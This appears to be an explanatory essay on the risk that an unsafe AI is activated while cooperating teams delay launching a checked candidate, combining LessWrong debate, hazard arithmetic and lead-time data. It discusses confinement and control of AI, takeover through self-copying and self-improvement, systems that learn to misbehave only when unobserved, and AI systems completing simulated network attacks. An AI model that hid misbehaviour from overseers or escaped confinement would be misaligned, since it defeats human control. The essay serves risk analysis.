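# The risk that an unsafe AI is switched on while several teams wait to activate a safe one

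## The proposal to build, check and wait, and the danger in waiting

Many AI researchers think that people may one day build AI systems that outperform humans at nearly every task. Some worry that such a system, if it had the wrong goals, could do irreversible harm. One precaution is for a developer to finish a system but leave it off while other people examine it. The examination can lower the risk from that system, but the longer it takes, the greater the risk that another developer will switch on a dangerous system, or that somebody on one of the careful teams will do so by mistake.

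An early, brief statement of this trade-off appears in a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The thread began with *The Need for Human Friendliness*, a post by the pseudonymous user Elithrion. The post probably dates from early 2013, since it uses the name MIRI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, adopted that January. The post is about a different danger. In its hypothetical scenario, MIRI works out how to make a powerful AI safe and builds one before anyone else builds a dangerous one. A year and a half later, its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, turns out to be "god-emperor" of everything within reach, because he had directed the AI to serve his own ends and told nobody outside his circle.

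Elithrion guessed that the chance of something like this, given such a success, was about 15%, and supported the guess by multiplying four numbers: 1 because nobody can see into anyone else's head, 0.5 because many people are selfish, 0.8 because a show of altruism wins more support than an open plan to take over the world, and 0.5 because people can act well enough to hide their motives. The product is 0.2, and Elithrion admits in a footnote that the numbers were heavily influenced by the answer they had to produce. The estimate is weak, but it still gives a reason to want some check on a successful team, since a check would be worth having even if the true figure were a few percent.

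The post suggests a few possible remedies. Cameras and microphones could record the main researchers, and a hundred volunteers could review every minute of the recordings. Lie detection might become much better, or some form of organisation might help, though the post describes it only vaguely.

In reply, a reader proposed that several teams each build their best attempt at a friendly AI. Every team would check every other team's system, and nobody would turn anything on until all the teams thought it safe. The teams would then launch together, and the new AIs would begin by comparing their goals. If any two sets of goals looked incompatible, all the AIs would shut down at once. If the checks work, no group could secretly build its own interests into the system that ends up running the world.

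The same reader saw three weaknesses in the proposal. Most of the teams might blindly accept whatever the most competent team submits, especially if that team is far ahead, and breaking up the strong team would make it less likely that anyone builds a friendly AI. Separate teams might also always produce slightly different goals, and then every comparison would end in a shutdown. Finally, there is "always the increasing risk over time" that a third party, or one of the teams by accident, turns on an unfriendly AI.

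The comment gives that last weakness one sentence, and the other two make it worse. If the weaker teams approve the strongest team's work without much scrutiny, everyone has waited for very little checking. If the comparison of goals ends in a shutdown, the teams go back to work and the wait starts again. In the original post, Elithrion thought that a world under a god-emperor would probably be better than the status quo and much better than any unfriendly outcome. The arrangement therefore protects people from an outcome Elithrion considered tolerable by prolonging their exposure to the one Elithrion considered worst. It might still be worthwhile, but only if the delay is short or the outside danger is small.

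### What "friendly" and "unfriendly" mean

"Friendly" has a technical sense here. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) use it for an AI whose utility function (the measure by which it ranks outcomes) contains human, or at least humane, values. The term dates back at least to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), published by MIRI under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that friendliness has to be built in on purpose, because a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would seek resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would have a use for the matter and energy that people live on.

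An unfriendly AI ("uFAI" in LessWrong shorthand) therefore does not have to hate anyone. The usual example is a paperclip-maximizer, which turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. It appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, another LessWrong discussion, where one contributor worried more about an intermediate case, a "semi-FAI" that leaves humanity alive in a world worse than one with no minds in it.

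Users in Elithrion's thread also disagreed about what counts as "provably friendly". Elithrion applied the term to an AI that would correctly pursue complex human-like values, even if those values were one person's. Another user replied that an AI that gives its designer ultimate power over humanity is almost certainly not friendly, whatever the designer has proved about it.

The term *unsafe system* avoids most of this quarrel. It means a system that would cause a catastrophe if somebody activated it, and it does not matter whether the cause is a paperclip goal, a half-right copy of human values or a plain bug. (Whether one person's permanent rule over everyone is a catastrophe remains a matter of opinion. Elithrion seems to have thought not.)

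A *candidate* is an AI system that its builders hope is safe but have not yet activated. *Participating teams* are developers that have agreed to delay activation and let others check their work. A *third party* is anyone outside that agreement who might activate an AI system, such as a rival company, a state, or a thief with a stolen copy of a participating team's candidate. The *waiting window* is the time from when a team could activate its candidate to when it does. If a team finishes its candidate in March and activates it in November, when the other teams approve, the window is eight months long.

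The window opens when the team is able to launch, before anyone knows whether the launch would be safe. If a team switches on its own candidate by mistake, as in the accidents in the 2013 comment, the system could be safe or unsafe, because the checks meant to determine this are not finished.

### Degrees of activation

In practice, developers let a system act on the world in steps rather than with a single switch. *Activation* (or launch) refers to all of these steps, which depend on the system's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run a full copy of the system.

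| Degree of activation | What the system can affect | How the developer takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The training computers, and any tools or practice tasks the developer connects to them | Stop the run |
| Internal test | The test environment, and whatever lies outside it if the walls leak | End the test |
| Internal use | The developer's own code, files and staff | Withdraw access, then look for whatever the system changed |
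| Restricted release | Selected customers and outside testers | Close their accounts |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Shut down the service, though its effects so far remain |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy, on any suitable machine | No reliable way, because other people hold the copies |

Each step down the table lets the system reach more people and is harder for the developer to reverse. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer control how the system is used. The upper rows also carry some danger, because a system in training is already running and choosing actions. If it were capable enough and had a route to the outside, an internal test could do what the 2013 commenter feared from a launch. A system is strictly off only when its weights are a file on a disk that nobody is running.

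Elithrion doubted that anyone could make a group safe by reviewing its code once it was all written, because talented programmers would have a good chance of hiding whatever they liked. They could also change a few key lines at the last moment, so that the AI served the wishes of the people in the room instead of those of the people in the world, and then launch it without further oversight.

A reply under *The Need for Human Friendliness* raised a harder problem. Much of what makes an AI friendly would be learned by the AI and stored in its own internal representations. An examiner would have to trust the tool that translates those representations into something readable, and trust the AI to answer questions honestly. The reply described this as not completely hopeless, because the builders would need readable representations for their own peace of mind. But each examiner would learn something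 about how to build such an AI, so the builders would have to trust the examiners not to destroy the world or use what they had learned to start a competing project.

Modern AI systems support the reply more than the post. They are produced by a training process that involves a lot of trial and error. The code that runs this process may be fairly simple, but the system's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody wrote by hand, so reading the code reveals little about what the system will do. Researchers have learned some things by examining the weights directly, but for most questions about behaviour they have to run the candidate, give it tasks and watch, which means activating it a little to find out whether it is safe to activate fully.

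Watching a system also may not reveal how it will behave once it has power. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared this to King Lear's problem of judging how people will behave once they have power over you when you have only seen them without it. A developer who tries to train bad behaviour out of a system may instead teach it to misbehave only when nobody could stop it. Even a long examination therefore leaves some *transition risk*, the chance that the candidate itself causes a catastrophe when activated.

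A mathematical proof could in principle show that an AI is safe without anyone running it. In the 2013 thread, one user defined "provably friendly" as having such a proof before anyone starts the AI. Another asked how much a reader would bet on being able to follow the proof for the particular AI that gets built. Someone answered "Very little," but thought the order of events mattered more. On this view, if MIRI had the theorems before it had an AI, it would be in everyone's interest for MIRI to share them with every group working on such systems, so that many people could check them and any of the groups would have a chance of building a friendly AI. But if MIRI already had a finished AI as well, an outsider could do nothing about it. No developer has a proof of this kind for a large neural network, so examiners have to rely on tests, which take time.

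### The same worry in later hands

Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also discussed the problem of delay. They were answering readers who wondered why people could not simply keep a dangerous AI confined, for instance without access to the internet. Their first answer was that confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and nobody should be confident that the humans would win. Their second answer applies even if confinement works. If one team has built and successfully confined a human-level or superintelligent AI, other teams are probably not far behind, and they may be less cautious. Governments will see how powerful the tool is, and a race to be the first nation to have it may reward speed over safety. Confinement may then only delay the danger, though Muehlhauser and Bostrom still thought it could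 be a useful extra precaution during development.

The teams in the LessWrong comment plan to launch as soon as they all agree, whereas the confined AI here may never be fit to launch. The risk is the same in both cases, because someone else could switch on an unsafe AI while the careful team's system sits idle. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also argue that rivals are probably close to having the knowledge and hardware that allowed one team to succeed.

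In 2022 Karnofsky gave the name "deployment problem" to the dilemma of what a developer should do when it may be close to building extremely powerful AI. If it builds and uses its systems as fast as it can, it might cause a global catastrophe. If it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may deploy a dangerous system first. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, other people may still be building dangerous ones. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which each runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine that endangers every runner.

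In this version, the cautious developer waits because it cannot tell whether its system is safe, not because it needs another team's approval. It might have to wait even if it trusted all its rivals' motives. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might try to build a system without that extra effort.

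He hoped that the cautious developers together would always be able to stop the incautious ones from deploying dangerous systems, or stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. He thought they might well need powerful AI of their own to do this. That would be *defensive deployment*, which means activating a safe system to protect against unsafe ones. A candidate system that is still waiting for approval cannot provide this protection.

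### The argument in steps

The LessWrong commenter, Muehlhauser and Bostrom, and Karnofsky together make a single argument, but its conclusion is fairly weak. A developer could accept every step and still decide to wait if the checks were likely to find a fault in the candidate AI that outweighed the added risk from waiting.

1. Somebody can build an unsafe system about as soon as anybody can build a safe one. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker explaining the institute's work guessed that the quickest route to human-level general AI is "some massive kluge" of existing methods, with an architecture very different from one that a safety-minded designer would choose. If that is right, the unsafe system may well come first.

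2. One activation of an unsafe system can be catastrophic. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons why people might get no second attempt. Plenty of cheap computing power may be standing ready when somebody finally finds the right software, so that the AI can copy itself across it quickly. And an AI that is as good as its makers at designing AI can improve itself, then use the improvement to improve itself again.

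3. The candidate protects nobody while it is off. Whatever it could do against a dangerous rival, such as finding the security holes the rival would exploit, it does only after somebody activates it to some degree.

4. The *hazard* does not fall to zero during the wait. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that somebody activates an unsafe system, given that nobody has done so yet. An agreement among the participating teams does not bind third parties, and it does not rule out accidents inside the teams.

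5. So waiting has a cost, and the cost grows with the length of the wait. Every further month adds a month of exposure to a catastrophe that the candidate, for as long as it stays off, can do nothing to prevent.

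## How the risk adds up over time

The comment under *The Need for Human Friendliness* referred to an "increasing risk over time", which could mean two things. First, the chance that somebody has launched an unsafe system by a given date rises as the date gets later. This is true as long as there is some risk each month, even if the monthly risk stays the same. In the same way, a person who drives to work every day is more likely to have had a crash after ten years than after one, even if their driving gets no worse. Second, the monthly risk itself may rise because more people become able to launch a system. Whether that happens depends on what outsiders do.

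*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. Without treatment, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the small daily risk "relentlessly accumulates over time" and also grows a little as the disease advances. Bostrom is mainly concerned with illness and ageing, which kill people while they wait for a superintelligence that might cure them. The risk that a rival launches an unsafe AI accumulates in the same way.

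### From a monthly hazard to a cumulative risk

The mathematics was developed to predict breakdowns and deaths. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to nineteenth-century insurance companies, which needed to price policies on ships and lives. A hazard is the rate of failure at a given moment, and the chapter compares it to a car's speedometer reading, which may be 45 mph now and different a moment later. The rate applies only to whatever has survived so far, since a pump that broke last year cannot break for the first time this year. During the waiting window, the world is what survives or fails, and it fails the first time somebody activates an unsafe system.

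If the hazard is 2.3% a month, the chance of getting through one month without a launch is 97.7%. The chance of getting through twelve months is 0.977^12, or 75.6%, so the cumulative risk over a year is 24.4%. Multiplying 2.3% by twelve gives 27.6%, which is too high because it keeps counting months after a launch has already happened. The same method would give 115% after fifty months.

Cutting the year into weeks, then days, then ever shorter steps leads to the standard formula, which IEEE's *Hazard Function*, an engineering reference page, gives for hazards that vary over time:

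cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−H)

The chance that nobody has launched an unsafe system by the end of the wait is exp(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole wait (an integral, if the hazard changes continuously). The cumulative risk is therefore 1 − exp(−H). At a constant hazard of 2.3% a month, H is 0.276 after twelve months and the cumulative risk is 24.1%. The risk would reach one half after about 30 months.

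One of the handbook's examples shows the effect of a rising hazard. A certain car fuel pump wears out with use, and about 30% fail within five years. If the hazard were constant and the five-year total were the same, 51% would fail within ten years. Because the pump's hazard rises with age, 63% do. Someone who saw only the five-year total could not tell whether the hazard was constant or rising.

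### Who might launch

The risk during the waiting period comes from launches by third parties, accidents inside the participating teams, and deliberate early launches by teams that break the agreement. The 2013 comment named only the first two, perhaps because the commenter assumed that teams who had agreed to wait would do so.

The total hazard is the sum of the three parts. Each part covers only launches of unsafe systems, so it depends on how often that group launches any system and how likely that system is to be unsafe. A team that breaks the agreement after ten months of checks may add less to the hazard than an outsider who is just as likely to launch but has done no checks.

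The parts of the hazard also depend on which teams have joined the agreement. When an outside team signs, its share of the third-party hazard disappears, but it adds its own chance of an early launch or an accident. The total hazard falls if the agreement makes the team more careful, but if the team carries on as before, the same hazard is just counted in a different category.

### An example with invented numbers

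Every input in this example is made up, because nobody knows the real values. At the start of the wait, two outside teams are capable of launching an unsafe system, and one more becomes capable every three months. Each capable outside team has a 1% chance of launching one in any given month, so a single team would take a little over eight years on average. Accidents inside the participating teams add a combined risk of 0.3% a month. The example assumes that no participating team launches early on purpose.

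| Length of the wait | Outside teams by the end | H | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if outside teams stay at two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0.084 | 8% | 7% |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.198 | 18% | 13% |
| 12 months | 6 | 0.516 | 40% | 24% |

These figures assume that the number of outside teams grows smoothly, by a third of a team each month, as if each new team became dangerous gradually. If one full team instead joins at each of months three, six and nine, the figures become about 7%, 15% and 37%.

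The last column shows the risk from waiting if the hazard does not rise. That risk accounts for 24 of the 40 percentage points in the twelve-month figure, and the new arrivals add the other 16. Most of the risk would therefore remain even if outsiders did not catch up.

The arrival of new teams matters more for deciding when to stop checking. With two outside teams throughout, extending the checking from six months to twelve slightly less than doubles the cumulative risk. If new teams keep arriving, the risk more than doubles, because the hazard rises from 2.3% a month at the start to 6.3% by the end, and later months of checking therefore add more risk than earlier ones.

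Accidents add little to the risk in this example. Without them, the twelve-month risk would be 38% instead of 40%. The rates of 0.3% for accidents and 1% for each outsider are assumptions, so this is not evidence that accidents are unimportant in reality. But if the outside hazard is anything like this large, participating teams cannot make a long wait safe just by being careful themselves. Including early launches, at 0.1% a month for each of four participating teams, would bring the total to 43%.

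### Teams that share a cause

The example assumes that the teams are independent. NIST's rule for machines is to multiply the survival chances of the separate parts, but only if the parts are independent. AI developers are not very independent. One published method could make several of them capable in the same week and give them all the same flaw. They may rent computers from the same supplier. A political crisis could push several governments to order a launch at once.

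Suppose the hazard depends on a single event that affects everybody. In nine cases out of ten the event does not happen and there is no danger. In the tenth, the hazard is ten times as high as in the example. The average of H is still 0.516, but the twelve-month risk is about 10% instead of 40%. The risk is lower because several teams would launch in the same bad case, and one unsafe launch is enough to cause a catastrophe, so further launches don't make it more likely.

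The previous calculation held the average hazard fixed, but a shared cause may well raise it, and with it the overall risk. If the original example describes a calm year, and there is a one-in-five chance of a crisis that triples every hazard, the twelve-month risk rises from 40% to 48%. Which calculation applies depends on whether the 1% estimate already included the possibility of a crisis, which people who give such estimates rarely specify.

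Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread of possible risks around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Bates uses a different kind of model, of catastrophes that need several steps to go wrong in turn, but the point also applies here. Two people could agree on the average hazard and still disagree by a factor of four about the risk of waiting a year.

Shared causes also affect how much a single remedy can do. If six teams depend on one supplier, a restriction at that supplier could lower all six hazards at once, whereas unconnected teams would each need a separate remedy.

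### Rivals who are sometimes safe, or who learn

The 1% in the example is the chance that a team launches an unsafe system. If it were instead the chance that a team launches any powerful system, the risk would also depend on what share of those systems would cause a catastrophe. If half would, the outside part of H would halve and the twelve-month risk would drop to 24%, the same as if no new teams had arrived. People who disagree about the danger of waiting may therefore agree about how eager the rivals are but disagree about how hard it is to build a safe system.

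The hazard could also fall because outsiders grow more careful. Bostrom considers a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He expects such a pause to end when a competitor catches up, but adds that the competitor may be persuaded to halt too if the case for caution is very clear and strong. The participating teams might make that case by telling outsiders what their checks found, such as a dangerous fault that every system of the same type is likely to have.

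Suppose each outside team's hazard halves every six months for this reason, while new teams keep arriving as before. The total hazard first rises slightly, from 2.3% to about 2.4% a month, because new teams add more hazard than the extra caution removes. It is back to 2.3% by month six and falls to 1.8% by the end of the year, even though the number of outside teams has tripled. The cumulative risk over the twelve months is 23%. It keeps rising through the second half of the year, although each month is less dangerous than the one before. It can level off if the hazard shrinks fast enough, but it cannot fall, because later caution does not undo a launch that has already happened.

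There is some reason to expect the hazard to rise instead. Bostrom thinks that if the general death rate changes sharply around the time AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall. One of his reasons is that systems just short of AGI could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to set off a major war. He is writing about deaths from all causes, but governments that fear a war might also be in more of a hurry to launch.

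### Draws from an urn

A popular picture of the danger from extra teams leaves out time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on whether Western developers should merge their efforts. In a comment on it, Aaron Scher compared each attempt to build an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of possible AIs. Some balls are aligned, meaning the AI has the goals it should have, and others are misaligned. More independent projects mean more draws, and since a single misaligned AI could be catastrophic, Scher wants as few draws as possible.

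He gives 5% as an example of the risk in one draw. If the draws are independent, the risk of at least one bad ball is 23% after five draws and 64% after twenty. The arithmetic is the same as before, with draws in place of months. The image shows how a group of teams can be dangerous even when each team thinks the odds are good because it looks only at its own system.

Each launch is another chance of switching on an unsafe AI, so the number of projects alone doesn't determine the risk. A team that launches a new system every few months takes that chance repeatedly, while one that keeps its candidate switched off hasn't taken it yet. Time matters too. Six outside teams over one month give six team-months of exposure, and two teams over a year give 24. At 1% per team-month, the two teams pose the greater total risk, even though there are fewer of them.

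Scher calls the draws only "somewhat independent". He points out that if every draw had to be the same colour, the problem would be more like one of differing beliefs, where the team most optimistic about the ball goes ahead. Real teams' draws are probably somewhere between independent and identical, since the teams copy one another's methods but do not train identical systems.

The urn analogy also leaves out the reason for waiting. The participating teams hold their candidates back so they can examine them, but nobody can look at a ball before drawing it. The mix in the urn changes over time too. Scher accounts for this by saying that the proportion of aligned AIs depends on how good alignment research is. A year of waiting might bring more draws from an urn with a higher proportion of aligned AIs, so the number of draws alone doesn't show whether waiting is an improvement.

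Comparing AI projects to draws from an urn leaves out the possibility that a safe AI might help to stop an unsafe one. If it could, more projects would also mean more chances that somebody builds a protective AI early. Scher grants that one responsible developer might change the outcome for everyone, but he thinks defence is generally harder than attack. If he is right, safe AIs would do little to offset the risk from unsafe ones.

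### A later launch may also be a worse one

Delay may also increase the harm an unsafe launch does. An unsafe system activated in month twelve may have more and faster computers to run on than one activated in month one, and may use better algorithms. Muehlhauser and Bostrom worry that cheap computing power could already be available when the right software arrives, and that worry becomes more serious as more computing power accumulates.

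Bostrom includes this build-up, often called an *overhang*, in his list of ways a pause could backfire. In his version, AI development stops while hardware and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use all the improvements at once, and AI may advance explosively, which he considers riskier than steady progress. People will also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

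An agreement among a few teams should produce a smaller hardware overhang than a pause by everyone, because third parties keep training and releasing systems that use much of the new hardware as it arrives. The public also gets to see the intermediate systems. This somewhat eases the concern about a sudden jump in capability, but it does less to ease the concern about outsiders, who will be launching more powerful systems at the end of the wait than at the beginning.

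In the worked example, there is an 18% chance that the first unsafe launch comes in the first six months and a 22% chance that it comes in the next six. If a launch in the second half of the year does twice as much harm, the expected harm over the year is about 55% higher than if the timing made no difference. The cumulative risk is 40% either way. (If any unsafe launch would kill everyone, the harm cannot double and this calculation does not apply. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so there may be room for a later launch to be worse.)

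The build-up can also raise the hazard. In the extreme case on Bostrom's list, a pause lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them any more. Anyone with a good home computer would then count as a capable outsider.

### What the arithmetic is good for without measurements

Nobody has measured any of these hazards. NIST's chapter lists a lack of failures among the common difficulties with reliability data, and the difficulty is worse here because a single failure would be a catastrophe. Manufacturers can run a few hundred pumps until they break, but nobody can run repeated trials in which several teams hold candidate AIs they have not yet activated. The rate of small accidents with weaker systems is at best an indirect clue.

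People can still use the formula to check whether their beliefs are consistent. If someone thinks a twelve-month wait would carry less than a 5% risk of an unsafe launch, then H must be below about 0.051, and the combined hazard from all sources must average less than 0.43% a month. If accidents account for 0.3% a month, as in the example, the outside teams, which contribute 48 team-months over the year, can each have a hazard of only about 0.03% a month. At that rate, an outside team would take about 260 years on average to launch an unsafe AI.

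Someone might believe that, perhaps because they think outsiders are far from being able to build such a system or that most powerful systems will turn out to be safe. But they would have to defend it as a claim about the outsiders, because the participating teams' good conduct would not support it. They could also reject the 48 team-months, which came from the invented rate of one new team every three months. That rate is probably the easiest input to replace with evidence, since developers often publish what their systems can do.

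## How soon others catch up with a team that waits

The worked example assumed that two outside teams could already launch an unsafe system when the wait began. A developer well ahead of everyone else would face no such teams at first. *Lead time* is how long the leading team could go without making progress before another team matched it. If a team finishes its candidate in March and a rival builds something equally capable in June, the lead time is three months. Until June no outsider has a system that powerful, so most of the hazard comes from inside the participating teams.

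The table below uses the same invented rates as the example, but the first two outside teams arrive only when the lead ends, and another arrives every three months after that.

| Lead time | Cumulative risk, 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| 3 months | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 6 months | 1% | 2% | 19% |

A wait that fits inside the lead adds very little risk, because accidents are then the only source of risk in the example. The risk rises quickly once the wait outlasts the lead. A three-month lead lowers the risk of a year-long check by only ten percentage points.

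A leading team can pause on its own and use up its lead, which Bostrom calls "frontrunner unilaterally burning lead". He finds this more attractive than a government moratorium or an international ban, partly because it needs no new regulator and is less likely to become permanent. Even if the first competitor to catch up agrees to halt too, the pause ends once more developers reach the same level. Bostrom thinks a very competitive industry leaves little room for such a pause. In 2026, he wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and he estimated the lead at a few months.

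A developer that holds back one system while training a better one may stay ahead of its rivals, but this does not lengthen the lead time, because they will still match the held-back system on the same date. An agreement can lengthen the useful lead. If the closest rival has joined, the participating teams need to worry about the closest developer outside the agreement, which may be much further behind.

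### When almost anyone could build one

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a scenario in which a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. A careful team in this scenario has no lead that would give it time to wait, because others can already build a dangerous AGI by the time the team has a candidate worth checking.

Bergal thought this was particularly likely if safe AGI was considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depended more on software than on computing power, and if organisations were bad at keeping their software secret, because their security was weak or because somebody was willing to extort the information from researchers. It would also be more likely if individuals could soon afford much more computing power, and if unsafe AGI turned out to extend existing methods more directly than safe AGI did.

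Bergal was extrapolating from machine learning as it looked in 2020. Large organisations made most of the advances, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers expected one another to publish, and a company that became secretive might have found it harder to recruit. She was not sure that the scenario deserved more attention than it was getting, and asked readers what they thought.

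Sotala's blog post *AI risk model* lists conditions that would keep the number of builders small. The key insight might be so hard to find that competitors take years to reach it, AI might need more hardware than most of them can afford, or governments might restrict who may build it. Sotala still thought that competition made a single developer unlikely to stay far ahead for long. Like Muehlhauser and Bostrom, he noticed that containing the first AIs gives other projects time to catch up. He added that with more projects, containment is more likely to fail in at least one, even if none is careless.

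Bergal's conditions hold only partly today. Leading developers no longer publish everything, and only they hold the weights of the most capable systems. But other developers publish the weights of strong systems some months later, so people who could never train such a system can download and run one. Bergal's condition about individuals' computing power is therefore less important than it seemed in 2020, because only one developer has to be able to afford the training if it then publishes the weights.

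### How long a leader stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a July 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee counted how many days each model kept the top score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, kept it for 352 days. Seventeen models held the top score after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and none kept it for a hundred days. The median was about seven weeks.

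The seven-week figure can understate a company's lead, because the count restarts whenever any model sets a record, including one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro narrowly passed it. On Epoch's scores, no other company passed GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5 came out. A developer that pauses does not replace its own models, so 103 days is the better estimate of GPT-5's lead time.

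Lee also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several of the leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant increases counted. In Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026, OpenAI's best model had 159.4 points, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, with overlapping margins of error. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between first and fourth place was about three and a half months of progress, which roughly fits Bostrom's "small number of months".

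These scores cover the systems that developers have made available for testing. Epoch lists but does not score an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a system that Anthropic initially kept from the public. An AI that a team was waiting to activate would probably have no score either. The leader's actual lead may therefore be larger than the gap in scores, although its rivals may have unreleased systems too.

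### How far behind the open-weight systems are

If every company near the top of the index joined the agreement, the closest outsiders would probably be the developers of *open-weight* systems, whose weights anyone can download.

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that the best open-weight systems were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight system available and found the most recent date on which the leading system had not been significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's gap, then averaged the gaps.

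Edwards and Emberson used a lenient test for catching up. Because every score is uncertain, they recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight system as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If its best-estimate score had to be strictly higher, the gap would be six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. The three figures for the same systems differ because "not clearly worse" is easier to reach than "better", and because the last figure is calculated as if progress were steady, when the record moves in jumps.

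The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight systems tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. Another test, listed on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page, measures visual reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture. Open-weight systems were about seven months behind on it.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports results on 70 short tasks testing one dangerous skill, breaking into computers. The easiest tasks need some technical background, and the hardest usually need a professional with ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight system from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed systems released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched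 one released five months before it.

AISI also tested the systems on long simulated attacks, and the gap there was larger. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a system stalls because it does not know how to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan.

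Open-weight systems now lag by four to seven months in hacking skill, down from six to ten months for most of those AISI tested in 2025. Epoch's measure of the gap in general ability widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The two trends are compatible, since a developer can catch up faster in one skill than in others, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The gap that matters to waiting teams is in whichever skill would make an unsafe system catastrophic, and no index measures that skill.

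Followers may also be catching up through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its system on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If followers rely heavily on distillation, they would catch up more slowly with a candidate that nobody outside its developer can query. Every lag in this section comes from systems that their developers had already released, at least to some users, so a system that stays off could have a longer lead.

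### Catching up with less computing power

A follower may need less computing power than the leader did, because developers keep finding training methods that reach the same ability with fewer calculations. This is called growth in *algorithmic efficiency*, and the hazard depends heavily on how fast it happens. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's computing power needs two years to reach the same point. If it grows tenfold every year, the same developer needs less than one year.

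Epoch AI's published scores and training estimates can support very different rates of improvement in training efficiency. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, used about a sixth as many and scored 7 points higher. The reduction in calculations alone is an almost threefold gain in efficiency a year, and the higher score means the full gain was probably larger.

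Comparing two systems from 2025 gives a very different estimate. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, with about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May got almost exactly the same score after training with about an eighth as many. If efficiency really grew eightfold every three months, it would grow several thousandfold in a year.

The second comparison cannot be measuring general progress in methods, since it compares two companies as much as two dates. Anthropic may have used more computing power than it needed, and DeepSeek may have tuned its system for public tests or learned from other companies' systems. The scores are also uncertain, with margins of error about nine points wide. More computing power also doesn't reliably produce a better system. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used almost eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI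 used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

Comparisons over longer periods are less affected by these accidents, so the threefold figure is more believable as a general rate. But a waiting team's lead lasts only until the fastest follower catches up. If one developer can copy a particular result within three months using an eighth of the computing power, the team loses its lead, even if most of the industry would have needed much longer.

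### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partner organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Mythos Preview was therefore at the stage of restricted release, active but unavailable to most people.

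AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the system starts without any passwords and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first system to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps.

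OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later, AISI reported that the model had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the important difference was that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Another company had released a comparable system to the public within a month of Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the promised head start for network defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

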